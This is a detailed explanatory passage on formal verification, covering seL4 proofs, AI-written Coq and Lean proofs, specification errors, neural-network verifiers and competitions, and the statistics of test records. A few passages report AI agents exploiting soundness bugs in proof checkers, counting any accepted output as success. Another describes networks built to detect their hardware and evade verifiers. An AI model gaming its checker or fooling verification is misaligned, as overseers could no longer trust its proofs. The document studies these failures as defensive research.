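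They then proved that each level refines the one above it. To do this, they defined when a lower-level state corresponds to an upper-level state. They showed that, from any pair of corresponding states, every step the lower level can take has a matching upper-level step, and that the resulting states also correspond. The C code therefore does only what the abstract specification allows. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result covers malicious programs too. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

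The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went to research and reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Before the C verification began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the code. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or similar mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

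Later changes also take a lot of work. Klein and the team needed about a person-year to re-verify the kernel after adding a feature that affected less than 5 percent of the code, because the feature broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, and that the effort rises with the square of the specification's length. Doubling the specification's length therefore roughly quadruples the work, which is a strong reason to keep a robot's stop function separate from its navigation software.

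The assumptions have proved to be the weak point. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works as modelled and that the start-up code, handwritten assembly code and processor cache management are correct. In 2009 the team relied on ordinary testing for the cache operations. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed that a cache operation could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw was in all previous versions, including verified configurations. The theorem was still valid, but one of its assumptions was false. For the following release, developers audited the code outside the proofs, and in *seL4 News* the foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

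Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can introduce errors into a correct program. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), Xavier Leroy's CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof of semantic preservation for a realistic subset of C, meaning that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

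kirancodes cites that result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post about a newer case. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a common data-compression library, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. They also proved that decompressing any compressed input under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes had another AI agent attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash the unverified part of the program that reads archive headers.

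All this is good evidence for the proofs, and it suggests that testers of a verified system can sensibly start with what the proof assumes or leaves out.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, writing proofs took so much labour that these methods were used only for small, critical programs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) surveyed results from 2019 to 2026 and reported that earlier automated systems for the proof assistant Coq proved between about 12 and 48 percent of the theorems they attempted. As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why language models struggled with real verification work.

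In July, Kan and colleagues reported complete success on a harder collection. Their system, Aria, gives a whole lemma (a theorem used to prove others) to a general coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Coq checks each attempt, and if it fails, Aria sends the agent the failing line and whatever remains to be proved. The agent can retry up to 30 times. Aria also rejects attempts that leave a gap in a proof or alter the lemma.

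The main test used Iris, a library for proving things about programs in which several tasks share memory. The researchers deleted the existing proofs, and Aria rebuilt all 4,257 in the four core modules in about 380 hours of model time, getting 79 percent of them right on the first attempt. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries.

The original proofs were public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that Aria's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. Better evidence is that Aria proved 72 out of 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although Coq versions of the same material existed. In every test, people had already chosen the lemmas and written their statements.

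Results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers use it. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 Coq theorems, and the best model proved 12. With Aria's feedback and retries, another downloadable model, Kimi K2.6, proved all 40 lemmas in an easy sample, but it often failed when a proof needed more than about fifty lines. The two tests used different theorems, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

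An engineer who uses an AI-written proof has to trust the proof assistant that checks every step, but not the AI. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a forged Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks proofs, and that an independent checker accepted it too. Lean's developers had a fix within a day of the bug being identified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different flaw, which affects only proofs that rely on running compiled code. Such bugs matter more when an AI makes thousands of attempts and counts anything the checker accepts as a success. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

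### Choosing the specification

Cheap proofs leave people with the task of deciding what to prove. An engineer might have written the emergency stop's requirement as "a walking robot must stop when it detects an obstacle":

G ((walking ∧ obstacle) ⇒ X ¬walking)

The faulty program satisfies this formula, even though the formula sounds right. The robot that restarts in front of an obstacle is halted, not walking, when the button is pressed, so the formula does not apply to that step. A model checker would therefore correctly report success.

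AI models make the same kind of mistake when they write specifications. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for 500 real software problems, mostly bug reports, and tests Claude Opus 4.8 on them. Without help, the model wrote code that passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the problems, but only 58.2 percent also passed an audit that searched for inputs on which the code differed from the known correct solution. Given a correct specification and a verifier, the model passed the hidden tests on 95.1 percent. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, which alone raised the figure to 88.2 percent.

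Asking the model to write its own specification and verify its code against it brought no improvement. In a separate test of specification writing, about 56 percent of the model's specifications passed an audit. By far the most common fault was that a specification described some of the required behaviour correctly but left the rest unconstrained, as the formula above does. The auditors were language models, so the audit results are estimates.

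Other projects divide the work similarly. For *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), an AI agent wrote some of the proofs and added several of the main theorems, and Lean checked all the proofs. Human reviewers still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties. This matters because a theorem like the zlib one, taken alone, would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged.

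An engineer can test a specification much as one tests a program. Ma and colleagues required each of theirs to reject the original faulty code, and also made small changes to the correct code to see whether verification then failed. For the emergency stop, the engineer could remove one condition at a time from the table of modes. With the obstacle check removed from Halted, the weaker formula still passes, which reveals the gap. It also helps to look for useless programs that pass. A robot that never leaves Ready satisfies even the stronger formula, so the engineer needs a second requirement, for instance that the robot eventually walks if someone presses the button while it is ready and the way is clear:

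G ((ready ∧ button ∧ ¬obstacle) ⇒ F walking)

These checks find only the omissions that a person or tool tests for. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

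## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Once developers freeze the crack detector, it is a fixed program like the emergency stop, and an engineer can try to prove properties of it. The problem consists of the network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of acceptable outputs. A tool called a verifier must either prove that f(x) lies in Q for every x in P or find a counterexample, an input in P whose output lies outside Q.

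For the crack detector, P might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a crack by at most 2 grey levels at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Q might contain every score above 0.7, the robot's threshold for reporting a crack. Testing can't prove that the detector meets this requirement, because a photograph of 10,000 pixels has about 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants. Most pixels can take five values within the allowed range.

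### A network small enough to verify by hand

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. Much verification research concerns the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, a ReLU unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1:

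h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 3. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This approximation is sound but too loose to prove the requirement, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. They can't both equal 2, since x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

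An exact method splits each unit into its active and inactive states. Within each combination the network is a plain linear formula, which is easy to maximise:

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

No case exceeds 2, which proves the requirement.

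Linear bound propagation lies between these two methods. Instead of a range, it gives each unit a straight line that its output never exceeds. When z lies between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU stays on or below the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This just proves the requirement without splitting. It improves on intervals because the lines record how each unit depends on the inputs, so x₂ cancels.

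If the requirement were y ≤ 2.5, the linear bound of 3 would be too loose to prove it. Branch and bound would then split one unit at a time and recalculate the bounds after each split. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so the requirement holds without splitting h₂. If h₁ is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier has to split h₂ as well. Both of the resulting cases have a maximum of 2. The proof therefore takes three cases instead of four, and in a large network the method can avoid many more.

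The network would violate a requirement that y ≤ 1.5. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, often by gradient search, which starts from some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises y fastest, within the permitted range. Starting from x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, where y is 1, the search increases x₁ to 1 and finds y = 2. Running the network on that input confirms the result.

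### How many cases there can be

Each unit has two states, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. All of them can occur if each unit computes the ReLU of its own input, because every pattern of positive and negative inputs then produces a different combination. A network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

The bounds often rule out most of them. If x₁ and x₂ in the small network ranged only from 0.5 to 1, x₁ + x₂ would always be positive, h₁ would always be active, and only h₂ would need splitting. This is one reason proofs are much easier for a small set of inputs than for a large one.

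Researchers have also shown that no fast verification algorithm is likely to work for every network. The result applies to networks with rational weights and piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. One list of linear inequalities describes the inputs of interest, and a second describes the outputs. Deciding whether some input satisfies the first list and produces an output that satisfies the second is NP-complete. If the second list describes forbidden outputs, such an input is a counterexample. NP-completeness means that a correct "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that seem hard.

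*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) includes a proof that turns logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses such as "a or b or c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for n clauses gives n only if every clause is true. Checking whether any input produces n is therefore as hard as solving the formula, and nobody knows a fast way to solve all such formulas.

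However, the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the part of the construction meant to exclude these values failed to exclude 0.5. A formula that requires a to be both true and false has no solution, but its network would accept a = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this half of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also filled a gap in the other half, which has to show that solutions are quick to check. Their short proof of a "yes" lists which units are active. Fixing these leaves a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly.

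Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that a requirement holds everywhere, is also hard with one hidden layer and one output.

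These results describe how the worst-case difficulty of verification grows with network size. They assume exact arithmetic and don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also proved that if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, verification time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft that it is clear of conflict or should make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had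 five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programming problems. It lets a unit's output differ temporarily from the value the ReLU function gives, corrects these differences one by one, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. The researchers found that after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

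One requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The advice with the lowest score is the best. Reluplex proved this requirement for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and timed out on four. It also proved, in less than eight hours in total, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead.

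In another case, Reluplex searched for 11 hours and found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. It also found that 35 networks violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice for a distant aircraft. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. All these results concern single pieces of advice. They don't establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on the whole control loop.

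Today these networks are easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 problems that used them, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three verifiers solved all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved the requirement in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. Many of the proofs took the winning tool about two seconds.

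### The 2026 competition

The competition, held every year since 2020, had 13 entrants in 2026. Its main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 sets of related problems, called benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gained none for answering "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The verifier NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems in a benchmark on classifying sentences, but its 86 wrong answers left it with a score of zero.

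The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and automatically adjusts its bounding lines to tighten the final result. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems unsolved. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

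The winner's results on seven benchmarks show how little the size of a network reveals about how hard it is to verify:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
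| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGGNet16 network is nearly 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. No verifier proved any requirement for the traffic-sign networks. The proportions also depend on the choice of problems. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the benchmark organisers removed images that a simple method could already verify, so a typical image would be easier to verify than the table suggests.

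SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It uses gradients to search for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops if those fail rather than using branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Some of this difference may come from other engineering choices, but for these networks, finding counterexamples seems to require much simpler methods than proving that none exist.

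Wrong answers can be hard to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof may go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. In one, each network encodes a logical formula that its designer knows to be solvable or not, so the right answer is known. The other includes counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual gradient searches. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this second benchmark, which its own team had proposed. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, as proof assistants do.

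The organisers also changed the rule for counterexamples very close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted small numerical deviations from the requirement, so one verifier could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for a "counterexample" to it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers calculated the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output broke the requirement exactly, the counterexample counted in full. If it fell short of breaking the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers could not use the result to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof. For example, if a counterexample has to produce an output of at least 3 and the organisers calculate 2.99995, both tools keep their points.

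### A proof about one photograph

Many of these problems concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each component. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces interest in this property to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the outputs of even the most accurate networks.

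The industrial site's operators want a detector that finds cracks, but a local robustness proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies. If the robot moves a centimetre to the left, the crack shifts across the image, and pixels along its edge may change by 50 grey levels instead of 2. The new photograph then lies outside the set that the proof covers. The proof can also hold when the network gives every image in the set the same wrong label.

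Robustness can conflict with what users want. Suppose a photograph shows a hairline crack only 2 grey levels darker than the paint around it. Changing each pixel by at most 2 levels can then erase the crack. A detector that reports the crack in the original photograph and is provably robust to such changes will also report a crack in the altered image.

Some benchmarks come closer to real conditions. MetaRoom covers images from an indoor camera that moves by only around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 requirements. Another benchmark joins the network being verified to a second network that generates road scenes from five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead. A proof can then cover a range of distances, but only for the images that the generator produces, which may not look like those from a real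 camera.

The sentence benchmark has a related problem. It represents rewordings of a sentence as lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them. The verifiers found misclassified points in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but these points need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

Proofs are more useful when the inputs are a few measured quantities than when they are images, because nobody can describe "every photograph of a crack" as ranges of pixel values. An engineer can describe "every aircraft that is near and approaching from the left" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, and the proof then covers every such encounter the network could receive as input.

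Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, produce similar outputs. They placed two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of units, and succeeded only with small networks. The requirement has to apply to the network's scores rather than its labels, because any network that assigns more than one label has a boundary where inputs on either side get different labels, however close together they are.

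Engineers combine proofs about neural networks with other evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater robot that follows pipes or cables using a neural network that labels sonar images. Its developers verified the network and parts of the control system, and also validated their models in simulation.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a proof easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's output for all inputs close to each image, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the bounds allow. This favours networks that are stable and easy to prove stable.

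Training networks in this way makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, did so on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a permitted change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, one network classified 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 percent as both correct and robust. At 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Networks trained without such guarantees can classify well over 95 percent of these images correctly.

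A wider version of the network at 2/255 classified more images correctly, 85.4 percent, but the certified share was only 60.3 percent. The verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 14.3 percent of the images, some of which may still be robust. Kaulen argues that verification has become a bottleneck, because a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can confirm its robustness in a reasonable time. He entered 60 problems from such networks in the competition, about a third of which had previously timed out, and the winner solved 38 of the 60.

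Each proof holds with certainty for its own image, but the share of images certified is still a statistical estimate. A robot could in principle run the verifier on each new photograph, but the answer might take a quarter of an hour and would show only whether the label is stable.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers usually round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders, so a network can give different outputs on different machines.

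Verifiers make rounding errors too. Katz and colleagues regularly checked Reluplex's accumulated error and restarted part of the calculation if the error exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. More rigorous verifiers round every bound outwards so that the exact result always lies within the bounds.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that even a correct bound on a network's exact output need not contain the output that the deployed network calculates with its own rounding. To demonstrate this, they built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order or precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

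The demonstration matters most when an engineer receives a network from someone who might want to deceive them. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a mechanism by accident, but rounding could still invalidate a proof whose bound is close to the limit. In the small network above, the proof that y is at most 2 leaves a margin of 1 below the required 3, far more than any rounding error, whereas a proven bound of 2.9999999 would leave almost no margin. An engineer can require a margin larger than any possible rounding error and fix the hardware and software version on which the network runs.

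The alternative is to verify the program that the machine will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 pieces of C code with known correct answers, from single activation functions to complete networks, for testing tools that attempt this. Szász and colleagues argue that proving guarantees for deployed networks takes much more computation than proving them for exact arithmetic.

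### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are also harder to verify because their attention mechanism calculates weights with exponential functions and multiplies them by other quantities that depend on the input. A ReLU network becomes linear once the verifier has fixed the state of every unit, but no finite list of cases makes attention linear. Splitting the ranges of the inputs or intermediate values into smaller pieces tightens the verifier's bounds, but they remain approximations in every piece.

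The vision transformers in the 2026 competition were tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. They classified about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a permitted change of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 requirements within 100 seconds each.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, which would be a remarkable advance. The benchmark is poorly suited to confirming this because its designers removed the images for which they found counterexamples. They warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

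Researchers working on language models have applied verification to larger networks by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, which has 124 million. For GPT-2, it checks whether the predicted next word fragment stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change very slightly. The method estimates how sensitive the output is to these changes and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, random sampling and gradient searches found some wrong results. With a factor of 2, they found none in the 450 combinations of input and size of change that the researchers checked, but the share of successful verifications at one size of change fell from 54 to 40 percent.

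A safety factor that was large enough in 450 checks is good statistical evidence, but it does not make the method a sound approximation, because the next input could need a larger factor. GPT-2 is also a 2019 model, and current language models can have thousands of times as many parameters.

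## Why learned systems are usually tested, and how much a test record shows

Proofs about the crack detector cover only single photographs and their near-copies. To learn whether it finds cracks, engineers test it, as they do with most learned systems. The usual argument for falling back on tests has four premises:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification of the task.
2. Proofs become too expensive as the network grows.
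3. The network contains no readable reasons that an engineer could check one by one.
4. Nobody can fully model the environment in which the system works.

Each is at least partly true, but some of them cause as much trouble for testing as for proof.

### How well the argument holds

Leahy and colleagues call precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verifying an autonomous system. Nobody has such requirements for "recognise a crack", which favours testing, because a test needs only an inspector's answer for each photograph. Engineers can still specify part of a task, as Katz and colleagues did for particular encounters between aircraft. Using a language model to specify the rest is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal logic are mostly well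 formed but often have the wrong meaning.

Proving ordinary code correct now takes far less effort than it used to. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods built and verified a complete system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, in five weeks, using a fleet of AI agents and some consumer subscriptions. The specialist had unusual training and does not claim that others would get the same result.

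But these agents mainly save the human labour of writing proofs. With a neural network, the main obstacle is computing time, because a verifier may have to work through an enormous number of cases, and there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Nora Ammann directs a programme on mathematical safety guarantees at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and suggests training an AI to find a certificate instead. A certificate is a compact mathematical object that implies the required property and is much easier to check than to find. Similarly, the factors of a large number may take years to find, but a single multiplication confirms them. Checking a certificate for a neural controller still requires some reasoning about the network, so certificates may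 save less work than this comparison suggests.

Nobody can read a network's reasons for its decisions, which also makes testing harder, arguably more so than verification. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) describes decisions that pass through hundreds of layers and involve millions of parameters. Verifiers can still split units into active and inactive cases without knowing what any unit represents. By contrast, testers rely on knowing which inputs they can group together. For example, an engineer can read in a robot's emergency-stop code that it halts for anything closer than 50 centimetres, so tests at 49 and 51 centimetres are good evidence about every other distance. Testers can't group photographs in this way, because nobody knows which differences between them matter to the network.

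Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model parts of the environment they do not know about, and that a system may change its surroundings. Designers therefore cannot prove that the robot will never miss a dangerous crack on the real site. Testers who photograph real pipes don't have to model the site, but they must assume that the pipes the robot encounters later will resemble the ones they photographed. Certification depends on a similar assumption. According to Fisher and colleagues, current approaches often treat the hazards as a finite set that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life.

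The argument therefore justifies testing the crack detector, but it is a poor reason to skip narrower proofs where someone can state the property and a verifier can complete the proof. It also leaves open whether researchers could supply the missing specification and the missing model of the world.

### Proposals for guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, may miss a serious failure, and later attackers may be more skilled. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures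 later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. For the inspection robot, the world model might describe how fast people walk, how the floor affects braking and how often the scanner misses a person. The specification might allow at most one collision with a person per million hours, and the verifier would calculate an upper bound on the collision rate.

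The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little, like the sound approximations used for code. They also allow several models or specifications at once, since any single one may be wrong.

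The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong. One of the proposal's authors, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, lists the talk among the two most substantive critiques.

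Replacing the problem of checking a system with that of checking a model of its world can be useful if the model is easier to check. The stopping-distance calculation for the inspection robot depends on bounds for speed, delay and braking distance. An engineer can measure all three on the site's floors, which is easier than judging the robot from thousands of encounters with obstacles. But to guarantee that an AI never helps anyone make a harmful virus, the world model would have to predict what any genetic sequence might do in a human body, and checking such a model looks harder than checking the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to formalise in general. They also fairly reply that testers need strong assumptions about the world too, chiefly that use will resemble the tests.

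Work since 2024 has concentrated on software. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this kind of verification. ARIA cancelled that phase of the programme because, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which verify its proposed actions first. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely.

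The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's main idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The best precedent is HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Its verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence about fixed code, but for language-model agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no single method that is sound, complete and scalable, captures the intended meaning, and keeps the agent useful.

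The two sides now agree on more than the title of the talk suggests. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint was about the same assumptions.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the crack detector gets each photograph wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets n photographs right in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, an engineer can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a probability of 5 percent, the limit satisfies

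(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 photographs without a mistake, the engineer can put a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a mistake. One mistake in n photographs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

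The number of tests grows quickly as the target becomes stricter:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

The last row is realistic for aircraft, as Fisher and colleagues give less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the typical requirement for catastrophic failures in aviation. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so even a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years without a catastrophic failure.

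Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Take somebody who has no other evidence and initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

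t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another ten hours without one is 99 percent, but the probability of another 1,000 is only 50 percent. Both papers were about ordinary software, but their arguments depend on counting failures, not on how the system was built, so they also apply to neural networks.

The level of confidence matters as well as the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A vehicle that fails on average once per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of completing a million without a failure, so the record supports the claim with only about 63 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence, the vehicle would have to drive about three million miles without a failure.

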